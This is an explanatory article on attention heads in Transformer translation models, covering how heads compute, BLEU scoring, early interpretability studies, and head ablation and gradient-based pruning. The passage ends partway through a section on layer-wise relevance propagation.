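# Attention Heads in Neural Machine Translation: Specialisation, Pruning and the Comparison with Decoder-Only Language Models

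## Encoder-decoder translation models and their attention heads

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on pairs of sentences, each pair an original and its translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network built for this task. In a Transformer, information passes between words through attention heads, small units that run in parallel, each with its own learned weights for choosing which words to draw on and what to copy from them. The base version has 144 heads. Whether they do different jobs, and whether all of them are necessary, became a research question of its own in 2019.

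*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) both found that removing many of the attention heads from a trained translation model reduces translation quality only slightly. Both papers studied encoder-decoder models, in which one network (the encoder) processes the source sentence and another (the decoder) generates the translation. Decoder-only large language models have since taken the lead in translation, so the 2019 results no longer describe the best systems. But attention works in almost the same way in these newer models, and it is easier to understand in a model that handles the two steps in separate networks.

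### One sentence through the model

To translate the English sentence "The cats slept" into German, a model first splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in the 2017 English–German model had about 37,000 entries shared between the two languages. Common words are usually one token, while rarer words are split into several, so the German "schliefen" (slept) might be "schlief" plus "en". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base model, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the second vector, the encoder's attention would have no information about word order.

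The three vectors go through the encoder, a stack of six layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The encoder outputs one vector per source token, and the vector for "slept" can now carry information about who slept.

The decoder also has six layers, and it writes one token at a time. It begins with a start marker and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose it picks "Die". That token joins the decoder's input, the decoder computes the next set of probabilities, "Katzen" follows, and so on until the model produces an end marker. (In practice Vaswani and colleagues kept several candidate translations in play at each step, which changes nothing about the heads.)

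A decoder layer has two attention sublayers, while an encoder layer has one. Decoder self-attention connects the current position to earlier target tokens. Cross-attention connects it to the encoder's output, which is the decoder's only access to the source sentence. During training, the decoder receives the whole target sentence at once, so a mask sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity. This gives those positions zero weight and prevents the model from copying the tokens it is learning to predict.

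### What a single head computes

A head multiplies the vectors it receives by three learned matrices and gets a query for each position that is gathering information, and a key and a value for each position that can supply it. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these go into the attention formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{T}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in each key, 64 in the base model. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for a position is the average of the values, weighted by that position's row.

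Consider one cross-attention head at the moment when the decoder has written "Die" and is about to write "Katzen". The query comes from the position of "Die", the last token written, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. The keys come from the three source tokens. Say the scores, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, are 2 for "cats", 1 for "The" and 0 for "slept". The softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by their sum, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is

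$$0.67\,v_{\text{cats}}+0.24\,v_{\text{The}}+0.09\,v_{\text{slept}}$$

Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 when $d_k=64$, the scores in this example would be 16, 8 and 0, and the softmax would put more than 0.999 of the weight on "cats". Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so keys with more dimensions produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would make training hard.

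### Many heads, and why one can come out cleanly

Each attention part of the base model runs eight heads side by side, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. In the notation of 2017, the layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, $W^{O}$:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_8)\,W^{O}$$

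Eight outputs of 64 numbers make a row of 512, and $W^{O}$ has 512 rows to match. Its first 64 rows only ever multiply numbers from head 1, the next 64 only numbers from head 2, and so on down. Cut $W^{O}$ into those eight blocks and the same product becomes a sum:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathrm{head}_i\,W^{O}_i$$

Joining the heads' outputs and multiplying by $W^{O}$ gives the same result as projecting each head separately and adding the results. For example, if two heads output the single numbers 3 and 5, and $W^{O}$ is a column holding 2 and 4, the joined row times the column is 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. The separately projected heads are 6 and 20, which also add up to 26. Removing the second head leaves the first head's contribution unchanged, so the layer outputs 6.

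Michel and colleagues write attention as a sum of one term per head, so that a head can be removed without changing the other terms in its layer. They multiply each term by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. Removing a head still changes the input to later layers, which process it nonlinearly, so the effect of removing one head out of eight on the finished translation is not proportional.

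Having several heads during training does help, by at most 0.9 points on BLEU, the translation score explained below. Vaswani and colleagues trained models with different numbers of heads, making the heads smaller as they became more numerous so that the amount of computation stayed the same. The score was 24.9 with one large head per attention part, 25.5 with four, 25.8 with either eight or sixteen, and 25.4 with thirty-two. These results don't show how many of the heads the finished model still depends on.

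### The way around a layer

Removing heads would be far more destructive without the residual connection. Each sublayer adds its result to its input $x$ and normalises the sum, giving $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x+\mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$. If all the heads in an attention sublayer are removed, it contributes zero, but $x$ still reaches the next sublayer. Voita and colleagues note that the residual connection is then an encoder layer's only link to the layer below. The layer can still transform each token's vector through its feed-forward network, but it can no longer mix information between tokens.

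The same holds for a single decoder layer that loses its cross-attention heads, since other decoder layers can still attend to the source sentence. If every decoder layer lost them, the decoder would generate German without any information from the English sentence.

| Attention type | Queries come from | Keys and values come from | Heads in the base model | Heads in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
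| Encoder self-attention | source tokens | source tokens | 48 | 96 |
| Decoder self-attention | target tokens so far | target tokens so far | 48 | 96 |
| Cross-attention | target tokens so far | encoder output | 48 | 96 |
| All types | | | 144 | 288 |

The base and large models both have six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight heads per attention sublayer in the base model and sixteen in the large one. Voita and colleagues trained the base model to translate English into Russian, German and French. Michel and colleagues used a large model that had already been trained to translate English into French. The same percentage therefore represents a different number of heads in each paper. For example, a quarter of the encoder heads is 12 in the base model and 24 in the large one.

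Attention heads hold less than a third of the base model's weights. Each head has four matrices of 512 by 64, or about 131,000 weights, and all 144 heads together have about 19 million of the model's 65 million. Most of the rest are in the feed-forward networks and the vocabulary embeddings, which head pruning does not change.

### How to read a BLEU difference

Nearly all the 2019 results are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and compare a model's output with a human reference translation. BLEU measures the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, each calculated over the whole test set. A penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. A correct synonym doesn't count as a match unless it appears in the reference.

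BLEU scores are only comparable on the same test set. The large Transformer scored 28.4 from English into German and 41.8 from English into French, which doesn't mean that its French translations were about 50% better than its German ones.

A gain of two BLEU points was large in this period. The Transformer's score of 28.4 for translation into German beat the previous best result, which came from a combination of several models, by 2.0 points. Two years earlier, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) had set a record by a margin of 1.0 point, and it reported that attention itself gave a gain of 5.0 points over models without it.

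A difference of 0.2 BLEU is close to noise. Michel and colleagues switched off encoder heads one at a time in a model that scored 36.05, and tested each change in score by resampling the test sentences 1,000 times. Some changes between 0.15 and 0.24 were statistically significant (p < 0.01), while others of 0.15 and 0.19 were not. A reader comparing the translations would be unlikely to notice changes this small.

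BLEU now compares poorly with newer metrics for scoring single translations. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compares automatic scores with human ratings on data from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly comparison of translation systems. On individual passages, spBLEU, a variant that counts subword pieces, reached a correlation of 0.566, against 0.744 for the team's own judge built on a language model. For deciding which of two systems is better overall, the gap was much narrower, at 0.885 against 0.920. Pruning studies compare two systems, the full model and the pruned one, so their BLEU scores are still somewhat informative. However, translations of a few kinds of sentence could become much worse even when the average score falls only slightly.

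### Decoder-only models and where the two kinds stand now

A decoder-only language model has no encoder and no cross-attention. It is a single stack of layers, each with masked self-attention and a feed-forward network. To translate, it processes one sequence containing an instruction to translate into German, the English sentence, and the German generated so far. At each step it predicts the next token, as the translation decoder does. When it is about to write "Katzen", the token "cats" is earlier in the same sequence, and a head in any layer can attend to it. The architecture therefore has no heads dedicated to attending to the source. Any heads that specialise in this do so as a result of training, and researchers have to find them by experiment. The mask also restricts how the model processes the source, since "The" cannot draw on the later token "cats" in the usual decoder-only model,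 although it can in an encoder.

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compare 60 systems and describe generative language models as the predominant approach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they class as a decoder-only model, was the best system in 14 language pairs. Only three of the outside entries they list rely purely on an encoder-decoder model, and none of the three has a place in the official ranking. A few others combine the two designs. The organisers also added NLLB, an encoder-decoder model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its best result was between eighth and tenth place, for translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with little training data.

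The evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, although it rests on automatic scoring. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks strong general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top of that year's entries. In *Hy-MT3*, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in its reasoning mode, scores 92.6 on WMT26 texts, while the commercial service Microsoft Translator scores 66.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges behind those scores, a possible source of bias, but a separate judge from OpenAI still scored it well ahead, 83.5 to 67.0. The comparison does not state Microsoft Translator's architecture, so it is only weak evidence about encoder-decoder models.

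It is much less clear how much of the lead comes from the decoder-only design. The purely encoder-decoder models at WMT25 had at most 3.3 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V3, one of the language models they were compared with, had 671 billion. Several small decoder-only models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, are also near the bottom of the 2026 ranking. An encoder-decoder model the same size as a decoder-only model and trained on the same text might close much of the gap, but these competitions were not designed to test that.

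## Interpretability of translation models before individual heads were studied

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention three years before the Transformer. It added attention to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a state vector at each step. Earlier recurrent translation models compressed the source sentence into a single vector, whatever its length, and did badly on long sentences. Most early research on the inner workings of translation models studied recurrent networks, which Transformers have since replaced.

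### Attention as word alignment

The 2014 encoder processes the source sentence in both directions and produces a vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before the decoder generates target word $i$, a small network scores every source position $j$ against the decoder's previous state. As in the Transformer, a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$ is an input to the prediction.

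This gives one set of weights per target word, whereas the base Transformer's cross-attention gives 48. In English-to-French translation, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

Bahdanau and colleagues described $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ is a translation of source word $j$. This was a natural reading in 2014. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, points out that the phrase-based systems of the time built each target phrase from exactly one source phrase, so their word alignments also explained their output. The evidence for reading attention the same way was four plots of example sentences. In one, "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", and the weights correctly followed the reversed word order.

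Another plot is harder to read as an alignment. The model translated "the man" as "l'homme", and when producing "l'" it attended to both "the" and "man". A strict alignment would link "l'" to "the" alone, but French has several words for "the", and the choice depends on the noun. So even in the original paper, attention was useful partly because it departed from strict alignment.

### How often attention and alignment agree

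Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of six recurrent systems with the output of fast-align, an automatic word aligner. For each output word, they checked whether the source word with the most attention was the one fast-align had chosen. The two matched between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time in five of the six translation directions, but only 14.9% of the time from German into English. In an example sentence from the German-English system, all the weights seem to be one position off, yet the system translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for this.

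The neighbouring vector may have been good enough. In a bidirectional recurrent encoder, the vector at each position carries information about the whole sentence, so a decoder could learn to get a word's meaning from the position next to it. An attention weight shows which position a model draws on, but the information there may be about a different word. The same caution applies to Transformers, where each vector already contains information from other positions after the first layer.

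Human alignments are a better standard than an automatic aligner. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used 508 German–English sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand, marking each link as sure or merely possible. They linked each target word to its most attended source word and calculated the alignment error rate:

$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

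Here $A$ is the set of links from the model, $S$ the sure human links, and $P$ all the human links, sure and possible. An error rate of zero means perfect agreement. The better of their two recurrent models had an error rate of 0.37, close to the 0.31 of GIZA++, a dedicated aligner, and the weaker had 0.60. Both models translated from German into English, the direction for which Koehn and Knowles measured 14.9%, so the language pair alone can't explain that result.

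Agreement between attention and the annotators' alignments depended heavily on the kind of word. For nouns, 68% of the attention fell on the source words that the annotators aligned, compared with 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 54% for all words together. The annotators linked nouns to 1.1 source words on average and verbs to 1.2, so the alignments were about equally concentrated for both. Of the verbs' attention that fell outside the alignment, 43% went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, and 14% went to punctuation.

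Ghader and Monz concluded that a model needs these other words to translate a verb. Attention differed more from the alignments when the model translated verbs than when it translated nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately, so the difference didn't seem to hurt. This is suggestive at best, since nouns come from a much larger set of words and are harder to predict whatever the attention does. Some earlier experiments that they cite are more convincing, because they changed the attention directly. Training it to follow alignments helped considerably on e-commerce text full of product names, but little or not at all on ordinary text.

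### Probing the internal states

Attention weights show only where information comes from, so researchers used probing to find out what that information was. They froze a trained translation model, ran it on sentences with known labels (such as parts of speech), and saved its internal vectors. They then trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors alone. If the classifier did well on new sentences, the vectors contained information about the labels. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a recurrent model without attention and found several kinds of information about source syntax in its encoder states.

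Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech and word forms, such as number and tense, from the vectors of translation models. The translation models were two-layer recurrent networks trained on TED talks. With vectors from an Arabic–English encoder, the classifier tagged 89.6% of Arabic words correctly when the translation model took whole words as input, and 95.4% when the translation model built its word vectors from characters. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix, which a model can detect only if it has access to the characters.

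The comparisons between models are more informative than the scores themselves:

- Removing attention from the whole-word model cut tagging accuracy on encoder vectors from 89.6% to 74.1%. In the decoder the drop was only from 86.7% to 85.5%.
- Vectors from the first encoder layer were better for tagging than vectors from the second, although adding the second layer improved translation, by 1.11 BLEU from Arabic into Hebrew.
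- A model that learned to copy Arabic sentences did so extremely well, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of models that had learned to translate.

The first result makes sense if training with attention encourages each encoder position to represent its own word, since without attention the decoder has no direct access to individual positions. The other two results show that tagging accuracy and performance on the model's own task can change in opposite directions.

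That is a symptom of the main weakness of probing: information can be present and unused. A classifier might recover the tense of an English verb from an encoder vector while the decoder ignores it and takes the tense from somewhere else. To tell the difference, someone has to change the internal state and see whether the translation changes. (Layer-wise relevance propagation, which other researchers applied to translation models in this period, traces a prediction back through the network's layers instead.)

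### Single neurons that control tense

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, did make such changes. A neuron here is one of the 500 numbers in a recurrent encoder's output vector for each word. They expected that separately trained models would arrive at similar important neurons, so they trained 18 models on different data, most of them for translation from English into one of five languages. They then ranked each neuron by its closest match in any other model:

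$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m)=\max_{j,\;m'\neq m}\left|\rho\left(x_i^m,x_j^{m'}\right)\right|$$

where $x_i^m$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over a set of words, and $\rho$ is the correlation coefficient. No labels go into this ranking.

They tested the ranking with ablation, which means switching off part of a trained model and measuring the change. Setting the top 50 neurons of an English–Spanish model to zero lowered its score by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. So the ranking picked out neurons that the model depended on. Many of them responded to fairly simple features. The two highest-ranked neurons mostly tracked a word's position in the sentence, and the third tracked which word it was. Others responded to text inside brackets, or to numbers at the start of a sentence.

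For the experiments on controlling translations, Bau and colleagues instead chose neurons by testing how well each one predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word in labelled examples. They then set the chosen neurons to new values and let the decoder continue. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present for 67% of 1,225 words, and present into past for 49%. In the Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the verb moved from "apoyó" (supported) through "apoyaba" (was supporting) to "apoya" (supports) as they changed the value. The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

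Number and gender were harder to control. With five neurons each, the success rates were 37% and 21%, and changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspected that the model spreads these properties over more neurons. For tense, at least, the experiment shows that the decoder used the information in that neuron, whereas a probe can only show that the information is present. The head studies of 2019 applied the same kind of test to larger components, ranking the heads, removing some and comparing the scores.

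### What an average over heads hides

The Transformer made attention harder to inspect because it produced dozens of sets of weights for every sentence. The first studies merged these sets to make inspection easier.

In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) trained a Transformer to translate English subtitles into Russian with the previous sentence as context. A Russian pronoun has to match the grammatical gender of the noun it refers to, and for English "it" that noun is often in the previous sentence. Information from that sentence could enter only through one attention layer, so any use of it would be visible there. The context raised BLEU from 29.46 to 30.14. When they gave the same model a random sentence as context, the score dropped to 29.69, so most of the gain came from the content of the real previous sentence.

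Voita and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads in that layer to find which source words drew most on the context. "It" came first, with an average weight of 0.376 on context words, and "yours", "you" and "I" were also in the top ten. So were "yes", "yeah" and "well", but these dropped out when the first word of each sentence was excluded. Attention to the context was also disproportionately high in short sentences, although the gain in BLEU was no larger there than elsewhere. So even in a model designed for this analysis, a high weight was an unreliable sign that the context had helped.

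An average also can't show whether individual heads specialise. Suppose one head out of eight puts 0.96 of its weight on the noun that "it" refers to, and the other seven put none there. The average is 0.12, the same as if all eight heads put 0.12 there, though only the first case has a specialised head. *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (2018), which studied words with several meanings, belongs to the same group of early studies, which took either the average or the maximum over heads. The maximum separates the two cases here (0.96 against 0.12), but it doesn't record whether the same head is responsible from one sentence to the next.

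Neither method accounts for what each head does with the words it selects. If every head had the same value matrix and block of $W^{O}$, the average weights would be enough to calculate the layer's output. But these matrices differ from head to head, so a head with a diffuse attention pattern may contribute much more to the output than one with a striking pattern.

### Syntax trees from single heads

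In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained base-size Transformers to translate from English into seven languages and examined the encoder's self-attention heads separately. In plots of the clearest cases, they found four patterns, with heads attending to the word itself, the previous word, the next word or the end of the sentence.

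Raganato and Tiedemann also tested whether any head's attention weights reflect grammatical structure. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The cats slept", "The" depends on "cats" and "cats" depends on "slept", the root. They treated a head's weights as the strengths of possible links, took the correct root as given, and computed the tree with the highest total weight. They scored each head by the percentage of words linked correctly across 1,000 English sentences.

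| Target language | Training sentences (millions) | Score of the best encoder head |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 51.4 | 36.0 |
| German | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Chinese | 23.9 | 38.9 |
| Russian | 9.1 | 36.1 |
| Finnish | 3.0 | 35.3 |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 35.1 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 31.8 |

These scores are better than the 10.1 from random weights, but only the best head of the English–Chinese model clearly beats the 35.1 from a trivial tree that chains neighbouring words together. A parser trained for the task scores 88.2. A head that always attends to an adjacent word could therefore match most of the results in the table without representing any grammar, and the higher-scoring trees did mostly link each word to the next. Raganato and Tiedemann concluded that every layer has at least one head that encodes a significant amount of syntax, which seems too strong given these scores.

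On the other hand, the test could easily miss a specialised head. It requires one head to supply every link in the sentence, so a head that reliably connected verbs to their subjects and did nothing else would get a low score. Raganato and Tiedemann also left all the heads in place, so their results can't show which ones a translation depends on.

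## Measuring how much a head matters

The two studies from 2019 used three methods to measure how much a translation depends on each head. Michel and colleagues removed heads and recorded the change in BLEU. They also used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a head, which takes much less computation. Voita and colleagues took the model's score for each token it generated and divided that score among the heads.

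### Removing one head at a time

Michel and colleagues call the switch $\xi_h$ a mask. A layer's output is the sum of $\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h$ over its heads, where $\mathrm{Att}_h$ is the output of head $h$ after multiplication by its own block of $W^O$. When they set a mask to 0, the model's weights stay fixed, so the rest of the model can't adapt to the missing head.

The large English–French model scored 36.05 BLEU when intact. Removing its 96 encoder heads one at a time changed the score significantly in only 8 cases, and in four of those the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points, for a head in the first layer, and the largest gain was 0.24. In BERT, an encoder-only language model from 2018, most of the 144 heads could also be removed one at a time with little effect on how accurately the model judged whether one sentence follows from another.

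It would be easy to read too much into the four gains. With 96 tests at a threshold of p < 0.01, chance alone would produce about one significant result even if no head mattered. Small gains can also disappear on new text. In a related experiment, Michel and colleagues removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. In the third encoder layer, the best single head beat the full set of sixteen by 0.12 points on the test set they had used to choose it. On a different test set, the same head did worse than the full set by 0.45 points. Across all 18 attention layers of the model, cutting a layer to one head made no significant difference on the new test set in half the cases. (Cross-attention suffered most, for reasons that belong with the discussion of alignment below.)

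Michel and colleagues also repeated the single-head removals on MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments very unlike the news text of the main test. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one tended to have large effects on the other. They concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important. That seems reasonable for the few heads with the largest effects but doubtful for the rest, since a correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one set account for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

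Backup between heads is the main thing that single-head ablation can miss. Suppose two heads both copy information from the previous word, and later layers need only one of them. Removing either head leaves performance unchanged, so both look useless, but removing both lowers it substantially. Michel and colleagues allowed for this by describing such heads as redundant "given the rest of the model". Testing groups of heads directly isn't practical. The large translation model has 288 heads, so testing every pair would take 41,328 evaluations, and larger groups would take far more.

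More recent work on language models suggests this is a serious limitation. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave each head a gate between 0 and 1. They fitted the gates twice, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head is facilitating the task if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and interfering if its gate closes despite the pressure to open, in which case removing the head should help. The gates of irrelevant heads follow the pressure both times.

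Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds and got quite different results each time. 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but fewer than 2% of heads in any model were facilitating in every run on syntax problems, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. A model therefore seems to contain many overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task, and whether a given head matters depends on which others are active. Heads that interfered in every run were very rare, at most 1.3% for any model and task, which is another reason for caution about heads whose removal seems to improve a translation. None of these tasks was translation, though, and heads in an encoder-decoder model may be less interchangeable.

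### Estimating the effect from gradients

The gradient score replaces hundreds of removals with one calculation. It uses the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$, the quantity that training minimises, which is lower when the model gives the reference translation a higher probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to a mask shows how quickly the loss changes as the head's output gets slightly stronger or weaker. Michel and colleagues define the importance of a head as the average size of this derivative. Over $N$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$, that is

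$$I_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|$$

A short derivation turns this into something easier to compute. Let $o_h=\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ be the head's term in the layer's sum for one example $x$. The mask affects the loss only through this term, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h}=\left(\frac{\partial o_h}{\partial\xi_h}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_h}=\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_h}$$

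In the intact model $\xi_h=1$, which makes $o_h$ the same as $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, and the score becomes

$$I_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x_n)^{T}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x_n)}{\partial\mathrm{Att}_h(x_n)}\right|$$

The score is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. If a head outputs (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Removing the head moves the mask from 1 to 0, a step of −1, so the estimated change in the loss is −0.5. The loss would fall, so the head is doing harm on this example.

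The absolute value matters because a head can help on one sentence and hurt on another. If the derivative is +0.2 for one sentence and −0.2 for another, removing the head would lower the first loss and raise the second, each by about 0.2. The plain average of the derivatives is 0, the same as for a head with no effect, while the average of their absolute values is 0.2. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value to be crucial in practice.

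However, the score measures how much a head affects the loss, regardless of whether it helps or harms the model. A head with a derivative of +0.2 on every sentence also scores 0.2, although the model would be better off without it. Pruning by this score will therefore keep some harmful heads.

In a later blog post, Michel and colleagues point out that removing heads one by one takes a separate run for each of the 288 heads, plus one for the intact model. The gradient method takes far less computation. It scores all the heads at once with one forward and one backward pass per example, which is no more than ordinary training requires.

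The idea came from image recognition. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, had used a first-order estimate of the change in loss to decide which filters to remove, and Michel and colleagues describe their own score as equivalent. Michel and colleagues also followed that paper in dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. In a two-head layer, raw scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do raw scores of 0.03 and 0.04. A head that matters little can therefore rank highly if the other heads in its layer matter even less.

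### Pruning by the gradient score

Michel and colleagues sorted all the heads by this score and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the lowest, without retraining. This method is greedy because it never reconsiders a head. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before quality noticeably fell. BERT has half as many heads, so both figures come to about 58 heads. Beyond that point, quality dropped sharply.

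The proportion of heads that could be removed also depended on the task. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads when classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and up to 50% when judging grammaticality or recognising paraphrases.

In the encoder, 88 of 96 heads could be removed individually without a significant change, but removing more than about a fifth of all the model's heads together was harmful. Some of the difference arises because the second experiment included the decoder's heads, but backup is probably a large part of it. The first removals use up the model's spare capacity, and later ones remove heads that have become necessary. Letting the remaining weights adapt allows far more pruning, as Voita and colleagues found with trained gates.

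Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order given by the single-head BLEU changes. This worked less well than the gradient order, even though the BLEU changes come from real removals and the gradients only estimate the effect of removal. Noise is a plausible explanation, since most of the BLEU changes were too small to be statistically significant and their order was therefore partly random. The loss is a finer measure because it responds to small changes in probability even when the translation stays the same.

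Masking a head doesn't make a model faster, because the computer still calculates the head's output before multiplying it by zero. Deleting half of BERT's heads made the model 17.5% faster when it processed 16 or more examples at once, but only 1.9% faster with one example at a time.

### Where the gradient estimate goes wrong

Removing a head changes the input to later layers and therefore the gradients, so a ranking from the intact model becomes less accurate as pruning continues. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) therefore recomputes its importance scores after every removal, which takes more computation.

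The estimate can also be wrong for the very first head. A derivative describes a tiny change in the mask, while a removal takes the mask all the way to 0. Suppose that the loss depends on one mask like this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi)=\mathcal{L}(1)-0.1(\xi-1)+0.4(\xi-1)^2$$

The slope at $\xi=1$ is −0.1, so the gradient method predicts that removal will raise the loss by 0.1. Setting $\xi=0$ gives the true increase, 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The estimate is a fifth of the true increase because it leaves out the squared term.

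Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied errors of this kind in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They estimated the effect of activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input. Masking replaces the output with zero instead, but the algebra is the same. They found that most of the error comes from nonlinear operations later in the network, so inspecting the component itself is little help in judging whether its score is reliable.

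Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the squared term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the example above, this gives 0.4/0.1 = 4. A result far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, while a result near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the squared term to the estimate takes only one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the calculation into several steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same check would take little compute on a translation model like those of 2019.

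Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) say in *Entropy Meets Importance* that the original score is still widely used. When they pruned BERT with it, accuracy fell sharply past a certain point. Some of the heads removed at that point had attended strongly to the words that decided a sentence's sentiment, while some of the remaining heads attended mostly to uninformative words.

Choi and colleagues attribute this to the score ignoring attention patterns. The formula uses only the head's output and the gradient, so a head that focuses on one word can get the same score as a head that spreads its attention over the whole sentence. In principle that isn't a flaw, because if two heads in the same layer add the same vector to its output, removing either has the same effect, whatever they attend to. But when Choi and colleagues added a term that favours heads with concentrated attention, the quality of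 the pruned models improved by up to 15.2%. Perhaps the gradient score underestimates such heads more than others. It omits a second-order term in their bound on the damage from pruning, which grows with the squared magnitude of a head's output.

### Dividing a prediction among the heads

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed layer-wise relevance propagation to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, adapted the method to recurrent translation models. Voita and colleagues used that version to rank the encoder heads of a Transformer.

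Relevance propagation involves no removal and, in this version, no gradients. It starts with a single number $f$, the model's raw score for its most likely next token, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It then divides this number among the neurons one layer down, divides their shares among the neurons below them, and so on. The conservation principle requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

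$$f=\dots=\sum_{d}R_d^{(l+1)}=\sum_{d}R_d^{(l)}=\dots$$

where $R_d^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$. The redistribution rule gives each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$w_{u\to z}=\frac{W_{u,z}\,u}{\sum_{u'}W_{u',z}\,u'},\qquad r_{u\leftarrow v}=\sum_{z\in\mathrm{OUT}(u)}w_{u\to z}\,r_{z\leftarrow v}$$

Here $u$ is a neuron's value, $W_{u,z}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $z$, and the sum in the denominator covers all the inputs to $z$. $\mathrm{OUT}(u)$ is the set of neurons that $u$ feeds into directly, and $r_{u\leftarrow v}$ is the relevance of $u$ for the output $v$.

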